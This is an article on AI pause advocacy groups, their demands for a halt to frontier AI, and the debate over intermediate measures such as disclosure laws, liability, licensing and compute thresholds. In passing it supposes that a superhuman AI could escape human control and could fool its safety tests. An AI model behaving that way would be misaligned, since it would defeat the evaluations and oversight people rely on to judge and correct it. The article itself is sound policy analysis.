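# Intermediate policy demands of AI pause groups

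## Pause groups, the halt they want and the measures short of it

Pause groups are organisations whose main public demand is a halt to frontier AI development, whether for a time, until certain conditions are met, or for good. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and lawmakers often define it by the computing power used to train it. A halt means a binding stop to the training of more capable general AI systems. The groups fear that a system smarter than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.

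No government has imposed a halt. In the meantime, pause groups also back intermediate measures, which would not themselves stop frontier development. PauseAI wants developers held responsible for crimes that people commit with their models, ControlAI has drafted a licensing scheme, and PauseAI US campaigns for state and federal safeguards alongside a treaty. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether such measures help. Some expect each measure to make a stricter one easier to pass, while others expect it to satisfy legislators and reduce the pressure for a halt.

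### The organisations

PauseAI, which is separate from PauseAI US, is an international federation of local groups and national chapters. It started in 2023 and is now active in more than 15 countries. In its charter, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause on the most powerful systems "until binding international safety standards are in place", and adds that it does not want AI development to stop permanently. Its leaders treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they would back a better way if one emerged. They also say that PauseAI leaves most policy writing to others, including ControlAI and MIRI.

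PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, so one group's position is not evidence of the other's. PauseAI US asks for government regulation of the chips that train and run the most powerful AI, a pause on training runs above a threshold of computing power, and international cooperation. It is unusually frank about settling for less, telling supporters on its donations page, "If we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world." In a recruitment notice, it lists federal and state safeguards alongside the treaty as current goals.

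Stop AI, which goes furthest, calls on its social-media account for a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Its longer proposal would have governments ban much weaker systems as well, including any general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and destroy those that exist. The ban would begin with models trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic done in training, and the limit would then fall to 10^12, which is ten trillion times lower. Stop AI likens the lower figure to the power of IBM's Watson computer, but Watson's figure is a speed per second and the cap is a total. An ordinary laptop performs 10^12 operations in seconds, so the limit would cover far more than the comparison suggests. The group accepts that a fast phase-out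 could bring down infrastructure, but considers that better than extinction.

Stop AI's methods differ too. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its civil disobedience to that of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. A movement's more radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which researchers of social movements call the radical flank effect. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI's protests to look mainstream and to show how many people care.

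ControlAI focuses mainly on legislators. It wants laws that prohibit the development of superintelligence, and says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking US officials to support such laws.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants "an immediate and decisive halt" to advancing general AI, in the words of David Abecassis of its technical governance team. It has drafted a detailed international agreement to bring this about. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), no signatory may permit training above an upper threshold of computing power. Above a lower threshold, a developer must report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. MIRI sets the threshold for computer clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which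 would exempt most household machines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI advises against waiting and only keeping open the option of a later shutdown, but its technical governance team is preparing proposals for that case too, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

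The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which became known for a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, now wants a prohibition on superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that FLI's statement would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. FLI released a US poll with the statement. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% supported robust regulation. Slightly more respondents supported regulation than waiting, though this is an advocate's own poll and respondents could support both.

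Several organisations that work on the same bills are not pause groups. Encode, an advocacy group that sponsors state AI legislation, falls outside the category because a halt is not its main demand. So does CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include more federal investment in American chip manufacturing, so that the United States does not fall behind China in computing power. PauseAI, by contrast, would consider limits on how fast chips improve. The two groups could support the same transparency law but have opposite long-term goals for the industry.

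### What exactly would stop

The demands differ in what they forbid. PauseAI and PauseAI US want to stop frontier development, which is going on now. ControlAI and FLI name superintelligence, which on most accounts does not yet exist. Read literally, a ban on superintelligence would let companies train ever stronger models as long as none was superintelligent. But nobody can say beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* admits that a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. A workable ban therefore needs a proxy that inspectors can measure early, and MIRI's agreement uses computing power. If the limit on that proxy is set low enough, the ban becomes a full halt.

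They also differ in duration. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it holds that no experiment could show such a system to be safe forever. PauseAI wants a pause of no fixed length, to be lifted once there is good enough consensus that people know how to build safe systems and have the institutions to do so democratically. But PauseAI also writes in its proposal that the alignment problem, making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, may be unsolvable, and that training should then never resume. The assurance in its charter that it is not asking for a permanent stop therefore depends on the alignment problem being solvable.

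### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. In the October 2024 version, it demanded a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, through a treaty that all UN member states would sign (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). It would also approve deployments, after testers had checked the models for dangerous capabilities.

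A stricter rule would apply higher up. Developers could train a general system beyond GPT-4 only if its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI counted a model as beyond GPT-4 if it met any one of these tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters, a thousand times the example figure for approval;
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training;
- expected capabilities above GPT-4's.

The last test is meant to catch small models that better algorithms have made dangerous. Governments would check compliance by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers, among other methods.

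The February 2025 version keeps most of this but changes the political approach. PauseAI (2025) says that the AI safety summits held so far had produced nothing legally binding, and that treaty-making is slow and prone to vetoes. It asks for a faster process that no single country can block, and calls the involvement of the United States and China crucial. It also replaces the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. In extracts from an April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency and would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, as well as the instructions or values its makers give it.

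Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", the 2024 and 2025 versions list two items. PauseAI would ban the training of AI systems on copyrighted material and hold the makers of a model liable for criminal acts that people commit with it. The copyright ban fits the heading because it would deprive developers of much of their data, and PauseAI adds that it would slow growing inequality. PauseAI says liability would give developers more reason to make their models safe, but this need not slow them down. Neither item comes with a threshold, a draft clause or an account of how it leads to the treaty, so the list offers little guidance on what PauseAI will support short of a halt.

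The proposal also calls for both national and global action. PauseAI writes that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, "or California, specifically", because nearly all the leading companies are there. It then says that a lasting pause must be global, because no country can be expected to hold back for long while others press on. The two statements are compatible if a national pause is short and serves to get a treaty started. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is more doubtful. It says that "we should not expect a local pause" and describes another route, in which one of the few companies on which all advanced chips depend, such as the Dutch lithography firm ASML, could halt supplies. PauseAI also warns that a national pause might let a worse actor build the technology first, which could be worse than no pause. By that reasoning a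 partial victory is not automatically a gain, but PauseAI applies the reasoning to badly made pauses, not to disclosure or liability rules.

### Disclosure, payment and permission

PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* sorts regulation by the stage at which it applies: hardware and algorithms, training, deployment, or use. Sorting measures by what they make developers do is more useful for judging how close each comes to a halt.

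| The developer must | Examples | Can frontier training go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | A duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents | Yes |
| Pay for harm | Strict liability; liability for crimes committed with a model | Yes, unless the expected cost deters it |
| Wait for permission | A licence to train or deploy; limits on open-weight release | Only on the authority's terms |
| Stop | A treaty or statute imposing a halt | No |

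Disclosure is the furthest from a halt. It usually means publishing a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Several laws require developers to publish one. The EU AI Act places extra duties, some of which go beyond disclosure, on developers of the most capable general models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In a framework, a developer may promise to stop in certain circumstances, but it usually judges for itself whether they have arisen. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) objected that the policy of the AI company Anthropic let development continue for as long as companies considered it safe, whereas FLI wanted an immediate pause on systems that missed FLI's own standards.

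Liability discourages harm by raising a developer's expected costs. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its model causes even if it was not careless, while under ordinary negligence rules the victim has to prove carelessness. In both cases, the developer pays only after the harm has occurred. The outcome that pause groups fear most may leave no court to award damages, so liability can help prevent it only if the prospect of smaller claims changes what developers do beforehand.

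Licensing forbids developers from training or deploying a model until an authority approves it. How close this comes to a halt depends on what the authority requires. ControlAI's draft scheme would require a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP, and applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures. A company with good plans could continue. The agency PauseAI proposes would require a guarantee of safety, which PauseAI thinks nobody can currently give, so its licensing system would in effect be a halt. A legislature could change ControlAI's version into PauseAI's by rewriting one clause.

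Limits on open-weight release belong with the permission measures, although they apply after training ends. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A developer under such a limit could still train the model and sell access to it, so frontier AI would keep advancing.

A conditional pause is harder to classify. It is a commitment or law that stops development only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing, and training continues until then. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops certain work, other developers are told and stop related work, and everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty on the same principle, with government safety institutes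 deciding when the risk has become unacceptable. The campaign Stop the AI Race, which is separate from the group Stop AI, sets a different kind of condition. At its San Francisco march in July 2026, which the writer Robin Sloan (2026) describes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the campaign demanded that the head of every major laboratory commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

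One American bill contains both a halt and a licensing system. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and presented it with Representative Greg Casar three weeks later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators of the ban could face 20 years in prison. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors' summary lists no pause group as a supporter.

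Preemption could block some of these measures. It means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules, and in the United States it would chiefly threaten state AI laws. PauseAI US reports that its supporters made more than a thousand calls to their representatives, 500 of them against preemption, and counts the defeat of preemption as a success. These figures are self-reported and don't show how much the calls mattered. ControlAI's *How to Help* points out that the United States has no federal law regulating the most powerful AI systems. A federal ban on state rules would therefore leave nothing in their place unless it came with federal rules.

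## The view that intermediate measures lead toward a halt

On this view, a law that does not affect frontier training can still make a halt more likely. No single text sets out every step from such a law to a halt. PauseAI's leaders explain why public pressure would help any strong policy, ControlAI explains why national laws should come before a treaty, and FLI has described agencies and controls that could be used for a halt.

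### PauseAI's theory of change

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They argue that a movement needs one clear, simple demand, such as a pause, because it cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. While making this demand, they are building a constituency of voters who care about catastrophic AI risk, organised so that politicians can see and count them. They claim that this constituency is "net positive for any serious safety policy, not just a pause".

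Proponents of this argument imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes most of it, but does nothing because acting would use up political capital and her voters never write to her about AI. After six months of letters from voters, the same briefing would give her a position she could defend to colleagues. They say they saw this happen at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is thin evidence, since asking for more public support can also be a polite way of declining. But the argument also holds for weaker policies, because a legislator who needs political cover to back a treaty may also need it to back an audit law.

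Da Rui and Fournes borrow social movement researcher Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Letters therefore need not be eloquent, because politicians respond to how many people took the trouble to write. But for letters demanding a pause to help an intermediate bill, a legislator would have to read them as support for a law that does not contain one. PauseAI can point to one case of a politician interpreting pause demands in a similar way. It credits the Brussels conference with leading Brando Benifei, one of the EU AI Act's lead negotiators, to suggest conditional limits on development.

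For the pause itself, they set five conditions:

- a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty;
- enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
- enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

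The last condition reflects their belief that a pause will almost certainly follow some shock. They write that a sudden surge of public involvement can briefly make previously impossible goals achievable, but only for a movement that already exists.

PauseAI works mainly on the public mandate, the will of governments and readiness for the shock, and leaves elite opinion and the framework mostly to experts and policy groups. This division of labour follows the strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that durable movements need four roles: citizens who treat the concern as normal, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda from the margins. PauseAI sees itself as the change agent and names ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a heuristic rather than a law. The division of labour also leaves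 a gap, because ControlAI and MIRI both aim at a prohibition. More modest bills often come from groups outside the pause movement, such as Encode.

Da Rui and Fournes write little about intermediate measures themselves in the essay. They expect that as more countries adopt "governance measures", holding out will become harder, until a binding agreement is within reach when an opportunity arises. They also warn that governments lose leverage over AI companies as those companies' systems become part of public infrastructure and defence, which is a reason to pass measures early. But their "net positive" claim is that organised voters help laws to pass, which does not show that those laws then help to bring about a pause.

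### FLI's changing order

In 2023, FLI put the pause first and the rules second. Weeks after its open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out what governments should do about AI risks, whether or not the companies complied. Because regulation moves slowly and AI moves fast, FLI argued, a pause would "hold the moving target still". It made seven recommendations:

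- **Audits.** Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before deployment.
- **Computing power.** Developers would have to complete a risk assessment to get access to large amounts of it. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would check their customers' identities, and software in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
- **National agencies.** These would decide which systems to oversee, require impact assessments and act on the risks they found.
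- **Liability.** Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm.
- **Leaks.** Developers would have to watermark their models, so that they could take legal action against leakers. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March 2023.
- **Research.** Governments would spend more on technical safety, including at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratories.
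- **AI-generated content.** Standards would help people recognise it, and chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human.

FLI conceded that governments might not manage all of this in six months. The pause was meant to help regulation catch up, whereas people who defend intermediate measures today often hope regulation will help produce a pause.

No such pause followed, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now asks for a pause and intermediate measures at the same time. *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on frontier training runs until adequate oversight exists and a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years, along with licensing, auditing and liability. Three weeks later, FLI's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) gave the US Congress a more detailed version. A developer would need a licence to distribute a model that crossed any of several thresholds,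 such as 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens (small units of text) of training data. The developer would have to prove the system safe, and auditors could forbid its release.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) promotes, has 33 principles. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* reports that the declaration combines a moratorium on superintelligence with mandatory off-switches and legal accountability for AI companies. The declaration makes these demands in parallel, and FLI does not say that a country must pass the lesser ones first.

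### Steps toward a treaty

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes a sequence in which countries act at home first and then build enough agreement and pressure for an international treaty. Each country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous precursors such as automated AI research, and license advanced development. Before running a system, companies would also have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI believes that each country that commits makes a global restriction more likely. The national laws would be strict from the start, so the plan progresses by spreading strong rules to more countries rather than by strengthening weak ones.

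ControlAI's more modest steps are meant to persuade lawmakers. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that when a goal is too distant to tackle directly, ControlAI picks the most ambitious intermediate goal it can act on and measure. In Britain, more than 110 lawmakers have signed its statement describing superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. By signing, they call only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and do not endorse a ban. ControlAI then began counting the lawmakers' own public declarations about extinction risk, and had reached 21. It also helped submit an amendment that would put kill-switches in place for AI emergencies. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour believe each signature makes the next one easier to get.

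MIRI also allows for a staged approach. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an end goal for AI governance and include a plan for reaching it step by step from present conditions. They add that delay makes a treaty harder to verify, because AI hardware may spread and the chip supply chain may become less concentrated.

Another argument, from the 2023 debate over a moratorium, was that intermediate measures had to come first because governments had no way to monitor a pause, let alone enforce one. On this argument, governments should act immediately to register and monitor models larger than GPT-3 (a 2020 model that was by then well behind the frontier), enforce existing laws against AI misuse, settle who has the authority to ban a model, and set a date for an international moratorium.

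Every country would pass a law under which, from 2025, nobody could train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. If diplomats failed to create the regulator, no system could pass review and the ban would apply in full. This is the most direct link between an intermediate step and a halt that anyone in this debate has proposed, because the halt would take effect without a second vote by legislators. It also makes the first step demanding, since countries would have to accept a possible halt before they had negotiated one.

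### Information for governments

A government must be able to detect AI training in order to stop it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP. A national reporting law could start the register needed for this years before a treaty.

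For intermediate measures to lead toward a halt, the law must collect the right information and cover small enough training runs. Officials cannot learn where a developer's chips are from a published safety framework. The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025), and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have started at 10^26. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's treaty would prohibit new training runs of that size, but both fall below the EU's threshold.

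Information could also build support for a halt by alarming people, but officials would need evidence that is hard to dismiss, and current tests rarely supply it. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by the researcher Righetti to decide which results would persuade policymakers and the public, then design tests that could produce them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. A disclosure law that lets developers choose their own tests is unlikely to produce such a trial, and it could weaken the case for a halt if the developers' reports are mostly reassuring.

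### Agencies that could enforce a halt

A halt needs inspectors, lawyers and people who understand training runs, and governments cannot assemble them quickly. An agency that starts with audits could later take on enforcement. The Future of Life Institute points to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which began as a directorate inside the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more independence. FLI suggests that an AI authority could grow similarly inside the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. Scholefield and colleagues would build on the AI safety institutes that several governments already run and give an international network of them the authority to pause development.

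The agency would need power over training as well as release. Under FLI's 2024 proposal, auditors could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer could go on training a stronger one internally. The agency would also need counterparts abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finally, the agency's leaders would have to be willing to use their power. An agency that measures its success by how many systems it approves could become the most expert and powerful opponent of a halt.

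### Precedents that legislators can tighten

Once a threshold is in law, it can be lowered, often without a new vote. Scholefield and colleagues write that the EU AI Act leaves revision of its threshold to the EU's AI Office, and they regard the thresholds in existing laws as precedents for a treaty.

A threshold weakens if nobody revises it, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, and more capable models then fall under the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The proposals for international agreements that they reviewed set thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, so matching the strictest would mean cutting the EU's figure by a factor of 10,000. Even that cut would only extend the existing duties to more models. Legislators would still have to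 change the duty to report into a duty to stop, and the companies would have more reason to fight that change than they had to fight the original law.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), thinks child safety is the most promising way to establish mandatory testing before release, and that the requirement could later expand to broader AI risks, according to TechCrunch. A declaration FLI published compares chatbots to drugs and calls for mandatory tests for effects such as increased suicidal ideation. If that became law, it would establish the principle that companies must test products before selling them. Regulators would still need quite different tests for loss of human control, and would need to apply them before or during training, since a system could escape control before release.

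### Victories that keep supporters active

One argument for intermediate measures is that winning votes on them keeps supporters involved until a halt is possible. A treaty may be years away, but a state bill has a vote on a known date. The groups' texts support this argument only indirectly. Da Rui and Fournes argue that fatalism is self-reinforcing and that people need to see that their actions can have an effect. They add that volunteers tend to stay when they have clearly bounded work. Campaigns also give an organisation practice. PauseAI used an AI summit in India to test whether it could coordinate twelve chapters, which sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

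It is harder to say how many supporters would return for the next campaign. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers, that 30,000 people have contacted their lawmakers, and that about 2,000 are willing to spend five minutes a week on small actions. These figures show that far fewer people take part when more is asked of them, but not whether a victory increases participation.

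Supporters must also see a modest law as a step rather than the end goal, and whether they do depends on why they joined. In a comment under the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other AI risks or grievances. A law that addressed those concerns might satisfy them. PauseAI accepts some of this risk in its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses fears about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. ControlAI, by contrast, counts time its staff spend promoting concern about job losses as a failure.

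## The view that only a halt is enough

A person can support every state AI law on offer and still believe that none would prevent a catastrophe. Critics of intermediate measures add that these laws can use up time, attention and trust that a campaign for a halt needs. Staff at MIRI, PauseAI US and ControlAI have made parts of this argument, although each organisation also supports some measures short of a halt.

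### What the groups have said

MIRI, which has set out its position most fully, holds in its communications strategy that only a worldwide halt will save humanity (MIRI 2024). It fears that most bills will end up as "ineffective compromises" because legislators trade concessions to build coalitions. It thinks legislators will pass strong enough laws only once they understand that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore wants to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics treat as respectable, rather than nudge it.

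In the same document, MIRI makes a "less dramatic request" that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch". This means the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later chose to. Unlike a duty to publish a safety framework, this intermediate measure is directly connected to a halt, which could not work without it.

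Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and became its executive director, has argued mainly against weak or delayed pauses. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from around early 2024, she calls for an indefinite global pause. She rejects the assumption that companies may build what they like until someone finds an overwhelming reason to stop them, and says governments need not let them "build as much as they can and only inconvenience them a little". Many intermediate measures fit that description, yet PauseAI US also campaigns for such measures and against preemption. Elmore says she is careful about taking positions for the organisation, so her sharper remarks are not necessarily its policy.

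Miotti (2026) of ControlAI calls an international prohibition "the only solution" in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. But Miotti has also published a post titled *Stopgap Measures to Address Immediate AI Security Threats*, and ControlAI has backed licensing and kill-switches.

Stop AI demands a permanent ban, so no disclosure law could satisfy it, but this doesn't imply that it would want such a law defeated. Its distrust of safety experiments does give it a reason to oppose rules that let a developer proceed after passing tests.

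A group's response to a bill it distrusts matters as much as its opinion of the bill. If the group doesn't campaign for the bill, its staff are free for other work, and the bill loses only that group's help. Public criticism may lead legislators to strengthen the bill, but the bill's opponents can also quote it. If the group asks legislators to vote no, it joins the companies lobbying against the bill, and if the bill fails, developers have no new duties. MIRI's strategy document in effect commits it to not campaigning for compromise bills. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025), criticizes the way supporters presented a California bill. In these two texts, neither MIRI nor Soares asks legislators to reject a disclosure law.

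### Disclosure does not stop development

This argument is about facts, and the critics are largely right. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and holds them to their own commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so officials must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI, an advocacy group outside the pause movement, quotes Governor Gavin Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Even a company that complied fully could train a more dangerous model if its framework allowed it.

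Elmore sees a similar flaw in testing. She says safety researchers now accept that safety work means making a model more capable and then evaluating it. But developers must build a system before anyone can test it, and by then it may already be dangerous. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay by a supporter of a global ban, adds that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to fool its tests. It also questions what governments would gain from advance notice of large training runs if they had no rules about which runs to allow.

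Defenders of disclosure can accept all this, because they hope disclosure will reveal alarming behaviour and so build support for a halt. According to the same essay, published tests and protection for whistleblowers would make such discoveries more likely. But the warning has to come before the catastrophe, and Elmore, who says "the next warning shot is the shot," is not counting on that.

### Legislators may think they have dealt with AI

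The argument from false reassurance is that politicians will pass a modest law, tell voters they have acted and move on. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* raised this concern in 2024. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was a tougher predecessor of SB 53. Its critics in the article were not speaking for a pause group. They worried that if the weakened bill passed, lawmakers would neglect AI in later sessions because they believed it "took care of all that". They objected to a weak law that looked comprehensive, but supported a separate bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

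Legislators behind the first state laws have kept pressing for safety measures. New York followed SB 53 with the RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors. In a letter publicised by the California State Senate, legislators behind these laws then urged the leading AI companies to accept an agreement that third parties would verify. They wanted the companies to act immediately instead of racing while governments caught up, and said the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

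This is evidence against the prediction, but these legislators were the least likely to lose interest. A stricter bill would also need the votes of colleagues who care less about AI, and the letter provides no evidence about them. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a small request makes people more willing to grant a larger one.

A weak law can also block a stronger one directly. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns of a federal law that would set basic disclosure duties and stop states from adding stricter ones. Late amendments to SB 53 did something similar on a smaller scale by barring local governments from regulating frontier models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because the danger here lies in one clause, a group can oppose that clause and still support the rest of the bill.

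### Companies shape the rules and gain legitimacy

*The Storm Clouds* responds to an op-ed in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Tech Policy Press welcomes his opposition but fears that companies like his will set the terms of a federal standard. It argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none if it legitimises the industry's behaviour.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta called the law "a positive step". In *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025), Doris Matsui, a Democratic member of Congress, cites these responses as a reason to let states legislate. A critic could instead conclude that a law praised by the companies racing to build advanced AI does little to constrain them.

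However, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that tech companies quietly resisted SB 53, even though it was much weaker than SB 1047 and dropped that bill's liability for catastrophic harm. The Assembly's analysis lists two trade groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless amended, and it records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because companies can fight a bill, win concessions and then praise the result, their praise and their opposition are both weak evidence of how strong a law is.

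Elmore is more worried about how AI companies change the safety advocates who join them. She argues that most adopt their employer's values or stop speaking out. She guesses that, "generously", one in ten would keep their original aims and succeed in influencing the company. She reached a similar view about government when she worked on wild animal welfare and considered whether sympathetic people should take jobs in agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency to nudge decisions when they could. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, she decided that the agency would probably change them before they could influence its decisions.

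Her opponents reply that insiders can see what companies are doing and blow the whistle. Elmore answers that non-disclosure agreements keep most of them quiet. Staff at an agency set up to audit AI companies could change in the same way. But she was considering people who join an institution hoping to change its purpose, whereas legislators setting up an agency can give it the power to stop training.

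### Asking for less than one believes necessary

Unlike the other arguments, this one is partly about honesty. MIRI says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but give the public a "watered-down version". Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern the other guests raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

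Soares thinks modest requests also undermine the warning. If people believed that AI would kill everyone, he asks, "why would they be putting forth a bill that asks for annual reporting requirements?" In his view, listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive. He thinks politicians saw SB 1047 as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry in favour of its biggest companies. In a later comment, he suggested that the bill had also spread a false idea of the problem by implying that companies could largely solve it with annual safety reports.

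The honesty part of the argument does not depend on results. A campaigner who expects extinction but mentions only bioweapons to a senator leaves the senator misinformed, even if the bill passes. The campaigner can fix this by saying what they believe, and can still support a small bill. Soares agrees: he would tell the senator his view and then "work together in areas where our interests overlap". PauseAI US is similarly open with its donors. Honesty is therefore no reason to oppose a disclosure law, or even to refuse to campaign for one.

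The other part, that blunt messages work better, is a factual claim with little evidence behind it. Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047 to name the extinction threat and to include rules strong enough to address it. They did not follow this advice, and the bill still failed. A friend of his who helped write it concluded that it should have been milder, whereas Soares concluded that the mild message had failed. He concedes that the episode fits both views. His description of the bill is also somewhat unfair, because the bill would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm as well as requiring reports.

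His newer evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. This suggests that serious people will listen to a blunt warning. But praising a book is much less risky than voting for a law, and the members of Congress who praised this one in private would not do so publicly.

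A commenter under Soares's essay argues that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asks who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it. Soares recalls telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good for public debate, though he admits that this may be hindsight. If his recollection is right, he and the commenter disagree less about the bill's chances than about whether a failed bill that improves public debate is worth more than a modest law.

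### "PauseAI now"

Some people who share Elmore's fears would rather convince decision-makers of the danger first and discuss when and how to pause later. Elmore told one of them that "PauseAI NOW" is the simplest message to organise around, but also "an assertion that we are ALREADY in too much danger". In Elmore's view, governments should stop development first and then work out the technical details. If the assertion is factually correct, every month spent perfecting a rule adds to the danger, but governments would have time to design the rule first if dangerous systems were still some years away.

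For the same reason, she rejects what the writer Scott Alexander called a "surgical pause", which would begin when stopping would do the most good. Elmore compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge. Nobody knows where the edge is, and anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. Her objection applies equally to a conditional pause that relies on a danger sign appearing in time. Supporters of conditional pauses reply that they are easier to pass, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. That may be true, but a conditional pause does not help if the sign comes too late.

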